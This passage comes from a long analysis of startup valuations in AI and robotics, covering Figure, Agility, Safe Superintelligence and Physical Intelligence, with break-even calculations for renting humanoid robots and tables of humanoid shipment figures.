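A much lower rent is also plausible. Unitree sells humanoids for about a quarter of what Agility plans to charge for a year's rent, though Unitree's robots are less suited to heavy work. If competition pushed rents down to $30,000, Figure would need more robots than Amazon had built for all its warehouses by mid-2026. Lower rents would also attract more customers, which might make the extra robots easier to place.

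The calculation leaves out revenue from selling robots or licensing software, which would reduce the number of robots needed. It also leaves out the chance of failure. If Figure has an even chance of reaching $232 billion and is otherwise worth nothing, the average return is about 15% a year. For investors to earn 25% on average, Figure would have to be worth twice as much if it succeeded, which would take about 912,000 robots.

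Under nearly any reasonable assumptions, a $39 billion valuation requires a fleet of at least 100,000 paid humanoids, or some other business of that size. This doesn't prove that the price is too high. An investor can defend it if they think a business that large is likely, but not if they expect humanoids to remain a small niche.

### Whether robotics is dearer than software AI

Among the companies that can be compared, those in robotics are valued more highly per dollar of revenue than those in software AI. Skild AI's multiple is up to seven times Anthropic's, and Agility's is about 70 times. Skild's headline valuation may overstate the company's worth, as private valuations often do. But even if it were overstated by 48%, the average in Gornall and Strebulaev's sample of unicorns, the corrected multiple would be about 95.

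Investors normally pay a higher multiple for a company that is growing faster, though that can't fully explain the gap here, because Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year. But Anthropic has less room to grow because it is already so large. A hundredfold increase would take Skild's revenue to $10 billion a year and Anthropic's to $8 trillion, more than a quarter of the yearly output of the US economy. Anthropic warned before its listing that its growth may slow sharply, Ehsan reports. At Skild's current valuation, its revenue would have to grow sevenfold to bring the multiple down to 20.

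Investors can learn very little from comparing valuation with revenue when a company has hardly any revenue. Agility's merger price was 1,400 times its 2025 revenue, but about 7,200 times its first-half 2026 revenue scaled up to a full year. The gap is mainly because Agility took in about two thirds of its 2025 revenue, roughly $1.2 million, in the second half of that year.

Differences in profit can reverse a comparison based on revenue. Unitree earns 21 cents of net profit per dollar of revenue, while OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $1.09 per dollar of revenue in the third quarter. An investor could sensibly pay more for a dollar of Unitree's sales than for a dollar of OpenAI's, unless OpenAI's losses lead to much faster growth later.

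Valuations also depend on whether revenue recurs. Unitree has to make a new sale for each robot, while a rented robot brings in revenue every month. Nick Banich of Miebach Consulting told ION Analytics that buyers value robots as a service more highly than hardware alone for this reason. 钛媒体 points out that investors who see rent as similar to a software subscription may give Agility a software company's multiple. But Agility has to buy the parts for each robot before it earns any rent, and it plans to borrow to pay for its fleet. That makes it more like a truck-leasing company than a software company, and investors usually pay far less per dollar of revenue for leasing companies.

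## Companies valued in the billions before they have a product

Agility had some revenue to compare with its price, but investors have also put billions of dollars into companies with none. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), an AI lab, has released nothing since its founding in 2024, yet investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025. Physical Intelligence was in funding talks at a valuation of about $20 billion in October 2026, two weeks after it opened a test version of its latest models to outside developers. Investors in both companies are mostly paying for a team and its plan.

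### No product, no revenue or no published revenue

Reports on these companies often confuse having no product, having no revenue and not publishing revenue. SSI has no product for customers to buy or try. Physical Intelligence has models that developers can test, but no revenue, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Figure has working humanoids but does not publish its revenue, so its sales could be tiny or substantial.

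| Company | Product | Revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | none | none | $32 billion (April 2025) |
| Physical Intelligence | robot models in testing | none, according to Bloomberg's sources | $11.5 billion (earlier in 2026) |
| Thinking Machines | language models and a tool for adapting them | undisclosed | $12 billion (July 2025) |
| Walden Robotics | two-armed wheeled robots | undisclosed | $1.1 billion (July 2026) |
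| Figure | humanoids | undisclosed | $39 billion (September 2025) |

Made-up figures sometimes appear where real ones are missing. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), an analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch, warns of an automatically generated web page that lists $1.2 million of revenue for SSI.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, where he was a co-founder and chief scientist. He had earlier helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the modern boom in neural networks. On its website, SSI says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning a safe AI far more capable than people. It wants to avoid "product cycles", so it doesn't sell weaker models along the way as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

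| Date | Raised | Valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks, Alphabet, Nvidia |
| July 2026 | $5 billion | undisclosed | Nvidia |

SSI had ten employees when it raised its first round, which Business Day (2024) described as a bet on exceptional talent. Gross, then the chief executive, wanted investors who would accept "a couple of years" of research before a product, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Vet Sutskever’s Startup Reportedly Raises $1 Billion*. One of those investors was NFDG, a partnership Gross helped run.

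SSI's valuation rose more than sixfold within seven months, although the company had published nothing that outsiders could check. Fortune (2025) reported in February that Greenoaks, a San Francisco venture firm, planned to invest $500 million. Alphabet joined the round in the same week it announced a deal involving SSI, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company in June 2025. SSI refused, Gross left for Meta, and Sutskever became chief executive.

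Nvidia announced the latest investment in SSI on 27 July 2026, calling it a "substantial investment" without naming the sum (NVIDIA, 2026). A person briefed on the deal told Seetharaman of Reuters that it was $5 billion in shares. Nvidia invested after seeing some of SSI's secret research. SSI also gets access to Nvidia's newest chips and expects its computing power to grow about tenfold. Sutskever said the company now has research "worthy of scaling up". According to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026), SSI still has no plans to sell anything soon.

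The $32 billion valuation of SSI that many articles about the July deal give dates from April 2025. If Nvidia bought in at that pre-money valuation, it got 13.5% of a company now worth $37 billion on paper. At a pre-money valuation of $95 billion, it would have got 5%. The companies haven't said which figure is closer to the actual valuation.

Reports also differ on how much Safe Superintelligence has raised in total. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives more than $7 billion, citing PitchBook, while Calcalist's *Nvidia makes major investment in Ilya Sutskever’s $32 billion AI startup* gives more than $3 billion before Nvidia's investment. The three rounds in the table add up to $8 billion.

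In August, Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides owns shares in SSI, said the company would launch its first model within days. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) repeated the claim and reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. By 25 November, SSI had not released a model, product or research paper.

### Physical Intelligence

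Former Google DeepMind researchers and academics from Stanford and Berkeley founded Physical Intelligence in 2024. The company was valued at $2.4 billion in November 2024. A year later, its valuation was $5.6 billion according to most news reports, or $5.4 billion according to PitchBook. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, reports that the company raised money at a valuation of $11.5 billion in 2026.

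In late October, Physical Intelligence was discussing a round of at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, with two existing investors, Avenir and Lux Capital, in talks to lead it. The company had not announced a completed round by early December, so the $20 billion valuation remains under negotiation. The last valuation at which investors are known to have invested is $11.5 billion.

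The company opened its latest models to outside developers on 13 October. They can upload recordings from their own robots, adjust a model to their task and run it on their machines. Bloomberg's sources said this test version had made investors more interested in the new round.

Physical Intelligence wrote in its launch post that construction, surgery and warehouse work each require "an entire company". It plans to supply the model and have other companies turn it into machines that builders or hospitals can use. Its sales therefore depend on those companies finding customers first.

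At $20 billion, Physical Intelligence would be worth more than Skild AI was in January ($14 billion), even though Skild already earns revenue from similar software. Investors may believe Physical Intelligence has better models, or valuations of robotics companies may have risen since January.

Although neither company has revenue, outsiders can judge Physical Intelligence far better than SSI. A developer who loads Physical Intelligence's model onto a robot arm can see how often the arm drops things, and the company has also released an earlier model for anyone to download.

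### Other companies priced on their founders

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025. That July, before it had a product, it raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. It launched a tool for adapting language models in October and has since released its own models, called Inkling.

Thinking Machines became easier to judge once it released a product. In October 2026 its model Inkling scored 25 on an index of AI models' abilities and the smaller version scored 26, which leaves the company "far from the AI frontier", according to FutureSearch (2026). Nobody can score SSI, which has not released a model. A lab that needs to raise more money may therefore do better to keep a mediocre model secret, although a lab with an excellent model has good reason to release it.

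Project Prometheus falls between software and robotics. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, started it in November 2025 with Vik Bajaj, a scientist who had worked at Google, to develop AI for designing and making things such as computers, cars and spacecraft. It began with a reported $6.2 billion, partly from Bezos, who can afford to fund it without persuading outside investors that the plan is worth the price.

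Walden Robotics raised $300 million in its seed round in July 2026 at a $1.1 billion valuation. If that figure includes the new money, cash from the round made up more than a quarter of the valuation, and investors valued everything else, including the founders and their plan, at $800 million. By the same calculation, SSI's investors valued its team and plan at $4 billion in September 2024. If Physical Intelligence raises $1 billion at a $20 billion valuation, the new cash will make up only 5% of the valuation.

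Robotics companies that have a robot to demonstrate can raise similar sums. The Paris start-up Genesis AI raised $500 million at a $3.5 billion valuation in November to deploy its Eno robot (Dina, 2026, *Genesis AI raises $500m at a $3.5bn valuation for its Eno robot*).

### What a $20 billion price assumes

Suppose investors in Physical Intelligence want an average return of 30% a year for ten years. Money growing at that rate multiplies 13.8 times, so a $20 billion valuation would have to become $276 billion by 2036, averaged across the possible outcomes. A 14% chance of being worth $2 trillion would be enough even if the company were otherwise worth nothing, because the average would be $280 billion.

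If the chance is 5%, the average falls to $100 billion. An investor who wants a 30% annual return should then pay at most $7.3 billion for the whole company. One who pays $20 billion can expect about 17% a year.

The return an investor asks for matters as much as the chance of success. Venture investors often aim for 30% or more on each company because they know many will fail, but this calculation already includes the failures. An investor satisfied with an average of 15% a year needs only a 4% chance of success.

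| Chance of a $2 trillion company | Fair price today at 30% a year | Fair price today at 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | $20.3 billion | $69.2 billion |
| 5% | $7.3 billion | $24.7 billion |
| 1% | $1.5 billion | $4.9 billion |

A $2 trillion valuation would be higher than Anthropic's stock market value in November. It would also be well above the $1.25 trillion at which OpenAI was raising money that month, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). At 20 times revenue, a $2 trillion company would need sales of $100 billion a year. To reach that by charging $10,000 a year per robot, Physical Intelligence would need its software running on 10 million robots, more than twice the number of industrial robots working in the world's factories in 2024.

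The calculation also leaves out the new shares later investors will get. If those investors end up with 40% of the company, today's shareholders need the whole company to be worth $460 billion on average, which raises the required chance of success from 14% to 23%.

A 14% chance looks high compared with how venture investments usually turn out. Stanford found that fewer than 5% of them return even twenty times the money, and growing from $20 billion to $2 trillion is a hundredfold gain. Physical Intelligence's backers can fairly object that the average for ordinary start-ups is a poor guide to a leading AI lab's chances, but only a handful of leading AI labs have existed long enough to provide a better average.

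### Why nobody can measure the chance

Nobody has records of enough robot-model companies to estimate their chance of success the way insurers estimate the chance of a house fire from records of millions of houses.

Even following twenty such companies for ten years might not show whether their chance of success is 5% or 14%. The probability that at most one of the twenty succeeds is 74% if the chance is 5%, and still about 21% if it is 14%. These figures assume that the companies succeed or fail independently, but one advance in robotics could help all of them at once.

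Forecasts about SSI show how quickly such estimates can change. In August 2026, FutureSearch gave a 38% chance that the company would release or announce anything that year. FutureSearch (2026) cut this to 5% by 14 November and to 3% later that month. Some of the fall was inevitable as the year ran out, but the 38% also relied on Baker's claim about an August launch, which turned out to be wrong. A company's value in 2036 is much harder to predict than the answer to a clear yes-or-no question about a few months.

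FutureSearch forecasts the valuations of several other young labs. Its forecast for AMI Labs, founded by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, ranges from $1 billion to $9 billion. For Discovery Loop, another new lab, the top of the range is almost forty times the bottom.

Investors have some information that outsiders lack. Nvidia saw part of SSI's research, and robot companies can show their machines to investors in private. But the company seeking money chooses what to show, and waiting for better evidence can be expensive. An investor who liked Physical Intelligence in November 2025 but wanted to see customers first would now face a price more than twice as high, and the company still has no customers. A rising price can push investors to buy sooner, even if the evidence has hardly changed.

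### Why Nvidia may pay more than other investors

Nvidia can recover much of its investment in an AI lab through hardware sales, even if its shares in the lab become worthless. If SSI spent all $5 billion of Nvidia's investment on Nvidia hardware, Nvidia would earn back about $3.6 billion at its gross margin of about 71%, and would in effect pay $1.4 billion for its shares. A venture fund investing on the same terms would have no hardware profit to offset its investment.

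Nvidia saves less if chips are so scarce that another customer would have bought them anyway. But the deal also helps it fend off Google, whose chips SSI had mainly relied on, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Nvidia announced that it has also invested in Thinking Machines, as part of an agreement for the lab to deploy at least a gigawatt of Nvidia systems.

Critics call this circular financing, because a supplier gives its customer money that comes back as sales. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026) says such deals have lifted AI companies' valuations and added to fears of a bubble. Nvidia's investment is weak evidence of what SSI's shares are worth to an investor who has no chips to sell. Nvidia can easily afford the $5 billion, which is less than nine days of its revenue in its last financial year.

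### What limits the loss, and who bears it

Investors' first protection is the liquidation preference, the right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If all of SSI's investors have the standard kind, they will recover their $8 billion as long as the company sells for at least that much, which is a quarter of its 2025 valuation. If it sold for exactly $8 billion, employees who held ordinary shares would get nothing.

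The refund can come only from what the company has left. If SSI spends its $8 billion on computing time and the research fails, it will have no factory or inventory to sell. Its most valuable remaining asset will probably be its researchers.

Large companies sometimes pay for a start-up's research team even if its plan has failed. Adept, founded in 2022 to build AI agents for office work, raised about $415 million and reached a valuation of at least $1 billion. In June 2024 Amazon hired its co-founders and much of its staff, and reportedly agreed to pay $330 million to license its technology. The fee was about a third of the valuation but four fifths of the money Adept had raised.

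Amazon reportedly paid about $380 million in a similar deal with Covariant, a warehouse-robot start-up. That was well below Covariant's 2023 valuation of $625 million but more than the roughly $222 million it had raised, so its investors could get their money back.

This protection works only if the researchers stay until the sale. California law generally lets employees leave for a competitor, and a company that wants only two or three people can hire them directly and pay the investors nothing. Meta hired Gross this way after SSI turned down its offer. Thinking Machines lost two co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, to OpenAI in January 2026. Founders can also refuse an offer that their investors would accept.

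Startups also become harder for a larger company to rescue as they raise more money. Several large companies could easily spend $400 million on a research team, but very few would pay $8 billion for one. Nvidia's reported $20 billion deal with Groq shows that deals of this size are possible, though Groq had working chips as well as engineers.

Employees usually lose first, because many accept lower pay in return for ordinary shares or options. The pension funds and universities whose money the venture firms invest lose next. The firms' partners lose their share of the profits and perhaps their reputation, but still collect their yearly fees.

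### Criticism and reply

Critics object that a company without a product can go for years without any test of its value. SSI's valuation rose from $5 billion to $32 billion without customers, published results or comparisons with rivals to support it. Private demonstrations are a poor substitute for such evidence, as Magic Leap's investors discovered.

In February 2016, investors valued Magic Leap at $4.5 billion, more than two years before it had anything to sell. The Florida company was developing glasses that place digital images in the wearer's view of a room. Private demonstrations had impressed many of the investors, but some used bulky equipment that the company couldn't shrink to fit into a headset. The headset it launched in August 2018 cost $2,295 and reportedly sold about 6,000 units in six months. Magic Leap cut about half its staff in April 2020.

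Defenders reply that selling a product too early can distract researchers from a bigger goal, and that some of the best investments in AI had no product at first. Anthropic raised about $700 million in 2021 and 2022, before it released Claude in March 2023. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX provided $500 million of that. FTX went bankrupt, and its administrators sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. The shares would have been worth tens of billions by the time Anthropic listed.

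Neither case shows how often such investments succeed. Anthropic is famous because it succeeded, while most labs that failed quietly are forgotten. Its success is still evidence against a rule of never investing before there is a product, because investors who followed that rule missed one of the most profitable investments in history. But Anthropic released its first product about two years after its founding and soon showed that customers would pay. SSI is now older than that and has neither released a product nor shown that customers would pay for one.

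SSI may release something before it reaches its final goal of superintelligence. Sutskever said in late 2025 that even a "straight shot" could involve gradual deployment. An early release would give investors a way to judge the company sooner, though they have no date for one.

### Whether this is peculiar to robotics

Investors were backing software AI companies that had no product before the robotics boom, and they have paid more for them than for similar robotics companies. SSI's April 2025 valuation was 60% higher than the one Physical Intelligence was still negotiating eighteen months later. Thinking Machines' first round was worth almost seven times Walden's. Fusion companies also raise billions before they can sell any power.

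Biotech investors have backed companies without products for decades, since a new drug can take ten years to reach patients. But they have better evidence of the odds of success than AI investors do. Regulators require trials in stages, and records of thousands of earlier drugs show that only about one in ten of those that enter human trials is approved. A drug company's value rises or falls as the results of each trial come out. AI labs have no comparable series of public tests, and a lab like SSI can avoid outside tests altogether.

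Robotics differs from software mainly in how slowly a company grows once its product works. Anthropic went from its first product to a revenue run-rate of $81 billion in less than four years, whereas even excellent models from Physical Intelligence could spread only as fast as its customers built and installed robots. A robot company with no revenue should be valued lower than a software company with the same chance of success and the same eventual size, because its investors will probably wait longer for their money.

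## Whether robots earn enough to justify the prices

The valuations of Figure, Agility and Physical Intelligence make sense only if robots one day do an enormous amount of paid work. The robots must also do it more cheaply than people, and their makers must keep some of the saving even though dozens of Chinese companies sell similar machines for less.

### How a robot foundation model learns

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Physical Intelligence trained the model it introduced in April. The company started with Gemma 3, a Google model that connects pictures with words, and added a smaller network that outputs movements. Each training example contains the robot's camera images, its joint positions, an instruction such as "open the fridge door" and the movements that followed. The model learns to predict the movements from everything else. On most of the company's robots,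 it predicts one second of movement at a time, and the robot carries out at most half of that before the model predicts again.

Robot data is scarce because internet videos don't contain the motor commands that a robot's model has to predict. To record these commands, a person usually has to steer a robot through the task by remote control. One full-time operator would need about 150 years to make the roughly 300,000 hours of recordings that Bessemer Venture Partners estimated.

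Physical Intelligence gets more out of its data by keeping recordings that many developers discard, such as failed attempts and test runs of older models. A model trained on good and bad attempts without labels to distinguish them tends to produce something in between, so the company labels recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is put to work, its instruction specifies high speed, top quality and no mistakes.

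To test the labels, the researchers trained eight versions of the model on different amounts of laundry-folding data, four with the labels and four without. The model kept improving with the labels as the researchers added lower-quality recordings, but the extra data could make it worse without them.

Variety in the training data also matters. The model did much worse at new tasks when the researchers removed the fifth of the data with the most varied tasks than when they removed a random fifth. A company whose robots do only a few jobs therefore can't make up for it by recording those jobs over and over, so developers with many different customers or a lot of money for collecting data have an advantage.

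### Results in new places and on new robots

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. The robot had to follow sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying objects away or cleaning up a spill, and it followed far more of the instructions than the company's earlier models did. The score counts each instruction separately, which makes long jobs look easier than they are. If a robot gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a six-step job without a mistake only about 53% of the time.

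In another test, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all of the company's laundry recordings came from other robots. The model succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten of the company's most experienced operators, who worked by remote control and had never folded a shirt with these arms either. If skills move this easily between machines, developers can record them on cheap robots and use them on stronger ones. But the operators were controlling an unfamiliar robot, while a laundry would compare the model with someone who folds shirts by hand and almost never fails.

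Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time at tasks it was trained on, and 60–80% of the time at new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They say the training data is so large that they can't always tell whether a task is really new. The results also come from the company that sells the model.

*WorldLeague* (2026) reports weaker results for general ability. It tested 13 AI systems on 60 simulated robot tasks and counted a success only if the system reached the whole goal without breaking any of the task's rules. The best system, Claude Fable 5.2, succeeded on 13 tasks, or 22%. Because the tasks were simulated, the score can't show how often a real robot would fail at a particular warehouse job.

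Robots do far better on tasks they have practised, as Generalist's GEN-1 showed. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that a Chinese factory robot, the G2, completed 2,283 tasks in an eight-hour trial without an error. An error-free run of that length would be practically impossible if the robot's true failure rate were 1%, and would have about a 10% chance if the rate were 0.1%. So the trial suggests the robot reached roughly the 99.9% reliability some factories want, at least for one job on one day.

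The same article reports that Aitu's sewing robots separate pieces of fabric correctly 97% of the time and should pay for themselves in an estimated 18 months. A job can therefore be worth automating even if the robot fails fairly often, as long as failures are cheap to fix.

These results support investors who back robots for particular jobs more than they support those who expect one machine to do nearly everything. A 60–80% success rate in unfamiliar work is remarkable as research, but a person would have to stay beside the robot to deal with its failures.

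### Pre-orders, pilots and paid work

Announcements often lump together very different kinds of demand. A pre-order may cost the customer almost nothing. In October 2025, 1X opened pre-orders for its $20,000 home humanoid with a refundable $200 deposit. In a pilot, a customer tries out a few machines, and the maker sometimes pays much of the cost. A conditional order becomes binding only if the robot meets agreed targets. In paid work, a customer pays a regular price for a robot to get a job done.

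The table applies these distinctions to Agility's Digit and Apptronik's rival humanoid, Apollo. Its figures come from Nexithon Technologies, the technology news site GeekWire and Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

| Customer and robot | Stage | Number of robots |
|---|---|---|
| GXO, Georgia (Digit) | paid work since 2024 | three, according to Agility |
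| Schaeffler, car parts (Digit) | at work in its US plants | three according to Schaeffler, eight according to Agility |
| Toyota Canada (Digit) | rental contract after a pilot | seven, of which three were being installed in April 2026 |
| GXO, North Carolina and Tennessee (Digit) | agreed, starting in early 2027 | undisclosed |
| Amazon (Digit) | pilots completed | none |
| Unnamed related party (Digit 5) | conditional order | 1,000 |
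| GXO (Apollo) | letter of intent, starting in late 2027 | up to 1,000 |

The first three rows add up to between 9 and 18 robots, and the last two add up to as many as 2,000. Agility also lists the online retailer Mercado Libre as a current customer, though Mercado Libre itself announced only testing.

Nexithon Technologies writes that the Georgia warehouse is the only deployment a customer has confirmed. That seems too strict, since Schaeffler has also confirmed its three robots. But even by its own figures, Agility, the company with the longest commercial record, has very few humanoids in American workplaces.

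GXO plans to rent Apollo robots in large numbers, but only after they meet productivity and safety targets for each kind of work in trials that start in 2027. Apollo reached 96% of human pace in warehouse tests such as kitting (collecting the parts for one order or product), according to 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026).

### What Digit must do to pay for itself

Agility plans to rent out Digit 5 for $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance, plus a one-time deployment fee of $25,000 (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). These prices are illustrative figures from Agility's merger filing, but its $300 million order implies almost the same rent, $100,000 a year per robot.

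Suppose a warehouse pays $30 an hour for labour, including taxes and benefits. If Digit works as fast as a person, each hour it works saves $30, so it has to work 283 hours a month to cover its rent. At half a person's speed, each hour saves $15, so it has to work 567 hours. The next table shows how this changes with wages and speed, excluding the deployment fee.

| Cost of an hour of labour | Human speed | Three quarters of human speed | Half of human speed |
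|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 283 hours a month | 378 | 567 |
| $20 | 425 | 567 | 850 |
| $15 | 567 | 756 | 1,133 |

A month has only about 730 hours, so three of these combinations are impossible. A full-time employee works about 173 hours a month. At $30 an hour and human speed, Digit therefore has to replace about 1.6 full-time workers, which makes it unsuitable for a warehouse that runs a single shift.

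Spread over five years, the deployment fee adds $417 a month, which raises the break-even point at $30 an hour slightly, to 297 hours a month at human speed and 594 at half speed. If the customer stops after three years, the break-even points are 306 and 613 hours. GeekWire reports that Digit can work up to 20 hours a day, or 608 hours a month if it works every day. A half-speed Digit on a three-year rental would therefore not quite pay for itself, even at the top of the $15 to $30 range that Mayfield gives for labour.

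Human help changes the result more than the fee does. If a worker spends six minutes of every robot hour clearing up after the robot, the warehouse loses $3 of the $30 hourly saving, and the break-even point at human speed rises from 283 to 315 hours. At half speed, the saving falls from $15 to $12, and the robot would need 708 hours to break even, which is more than it can work.

Customers can also buy Digit for about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over five years that comes to $400,000, compared with $535,000 for renting. At human speed and 500 hours a month, a purchased Digit would save $12,000 a month after maintenance and pay back its cost in about 18 months. At half speed this would take just over four of the five years Agility expects the robot to last.

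Agility has put Digit's running cost at $10 to $12 an hour, which is probably closer to what the robot costs Agility than to what a customer pays. At $8,500 a month, a customer would have to use Digit for more than 700 hours a month to bring the rent down to $12 an hour. Even at 20 hours every day, the rent comes to about $14 an hour. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) gives a wider range for the running cost, $10 to $25 an hour, with a long-term target of $2 to $3.

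According to the venture firm Dynamo's analysis of the merger filing, the parts for one Digit cost about $150,000, installation costs $15,000 and servicing costs $15,000 a year, for a total of about $240,000 over five years. To cost $10 to $12 an hour, each robot would therefore have to work 333 to 400 hours a month for all five years.

On the same assumptions, Agility would keep $295,000 of the $535,000 in rent and fees, a gross margin of 55%. OpenAI and Anthropic have lower margins. But these are the seller's own figures, and Agility has built only about ten of the robots. Its actual direct costs in the first half of 2026 were many times its revenue. If a customer leaves after three years, Agility also has to find another customer for the used robot.

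### What GXO's robots have shown so far

At the Georgia warehouse, Digit lifts plastic totes off mobile robots and puts them on a conveyor (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand*, 2026). GXO says Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes there. Neither GXO nor Agility says how many hours that took.

The total of 100,000 totes doesn't show how productive the robots are without the hours they worked. If three robots had moved exactly 100,000 totes between June 2024 and October 2026, each would have moved about 1,200 a month. At Digit 5's rent, that would be about $7 a tote. A worker who costs $30 an hour and moves 200 totes an hour costs 15 cents a tote. The real gap is surely smaller, because GXO may have passed 100,000 totes long ago and may have had fewer robots at first. The companies could clear this up by publishing the robots' hours.

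Agility also reports more than 65,000 operating hours across all its sites. Nineteen robots would work about that many hours in a year at the break-even point of 283 hours a month. The accuracy of about 98% that Agility reports at GXO is measured only "while on-task", so it excludes time when Digit isn't working.

GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said the company hasn't yet earned a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years. GXO keeps ordering them. *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses* (Peachey, 2026) reported the latest Digit agreement in October. *Better robot hands, not Olympic-level humanoids, are what businesses really need* (Brady, 2026) reports that GXO is running pilots with five humanoid makers and that about a quarter of its warehouse workers leave each year.

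Repeat orders are good evidence that a well-informed customer expects the robots to become worth their cost, but they don't show that the robots already are. GXO has $13.6 billion in annual revenue and 150,000 employees, so it can afford to test several makers' robots for years and then choose the cheapest one that works.

### Robots with a longer record

Waymo's cars do far more paid work than any humanoid. Their paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week by late March 2026 (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). Waymo (2026) put its total at 270 million autonomous miles in September.

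Growth since March is harder to judge. FutureSearch notes that Alphabet gave no weekly figure with its results in July or October, and a spokesperson still said "over half a million" on 17 November. Growth may have slowed, or Waymo may be waiting to announce a larger round number.

Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's revenue, but the research firm Sacra estimates that it was running at $355 million a year in February 2026, when Waymo gave slightly more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about $17 a ride. At the same fare, 500,000 rides a week would bring in about $440 million a year. Across November's fleet of about 4,000 cars, each car would give 18 rides a day and bring in about $110,000 a year, slightly more than Agility plans to charge for a Digit.

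If Waymo's revenue is $440 million, its February valuation of $126 billion is about 285 times revenue. To match Anthropic's multiple of 20, Waymo would need about 14 times as many rides at the same fare. Its rides have already grown tenfold in less than two years. Waymo has shown that the public will pay for a robot's work on a large scale, but outsiders can't tell whether the fares cover the cars, charging, cleaning and remote support staff.

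Amazon's warehouse robots have an even longer record. The machines it acquired with Kiva in 2012 drive under a shelf, lift it and bring it to a worker, who no longer has to walk around the warehouse. Deutsche Bank analysts estimated in 2016 that the robots cut a warehouse's operating costs by about 20%. Amazon kept adding robots until it had more than a million, which is stronger evidence that they save money than the estimate is, because Amazon was spending its own money and could see the results.

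These robots succeeded partly because Amazon gave them an easy job. They move along a marked floor that people mostly stay off, and a person still picks up the products. Humanoid makers promise a robot that fits into a workplace nobody has changed. The record of older warehouse robots therefore shows that automation can pay, but it is stronger evidence for simple machines in redesigned buildings than for humanoids. Some of today's start-ups also build simple machines, and the record gives their investors more reason for confidence.

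### Who buys humanoids

The market-research firm Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). It had counted about 16,000 installations in all of 2025 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*).

Other counts differ, but they all show very fast growth. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoids. IDC counted nearly 25,000, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports a count of 19,100 by Smart Analytics Global and one of more than 30,000 by a Chinese industry alliance that included only Chinese makers.

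A shipped robot may do very little work. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) breaks down these shipments by use.

| Use | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Entertainment, performance, research and collecting training data | more than 60% |
| Service and guidance, for example in shops | about 19% |
| Manufacturing | 13% |
| Warehouses and logistics | 5% |

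Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 humanoids in six months. That count includes pilots, so probably far fewer do a job as well as the worker they replace. Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimated that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025 but that only a few thousand were working.

Two other estimates give industry a larger share. HSBC's Helen Fang estimates that factories account for about half of Chinese demand in 2026. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in the first half of the year. "Commercial" may include robots that greet shoppers or dance at events, which could explain part of the difference from Counterpoint. But definitions alone don't easily explain the gap between 13% and about half for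 factories, so the split remains uncertain.

Renting out dancing robots for trade fairs brings in revenue, but the customers are paying for novelty, which wears off. These rentals also don't show whether a robot could do a warehouse job. According to 东方财富网, most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places.

Sales of robots for collecting training data are even weaker evidence of lasting demand. The buyers are often other developers or publicly funded training centres, whose spending depends on the belief that useful robots are coming. If investors and governments lost that belief, these orders would shrink at once.

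Counterpoint Research expects service and industrial uses to overtake entertainment and research within five years. It had earlier made a bolder forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of new installations in 2027. Manufacturing and warehouses accounted for 18% in early 2026, so that share would have to quadruple by 2027.

### How cheap Chinese robots affect profits

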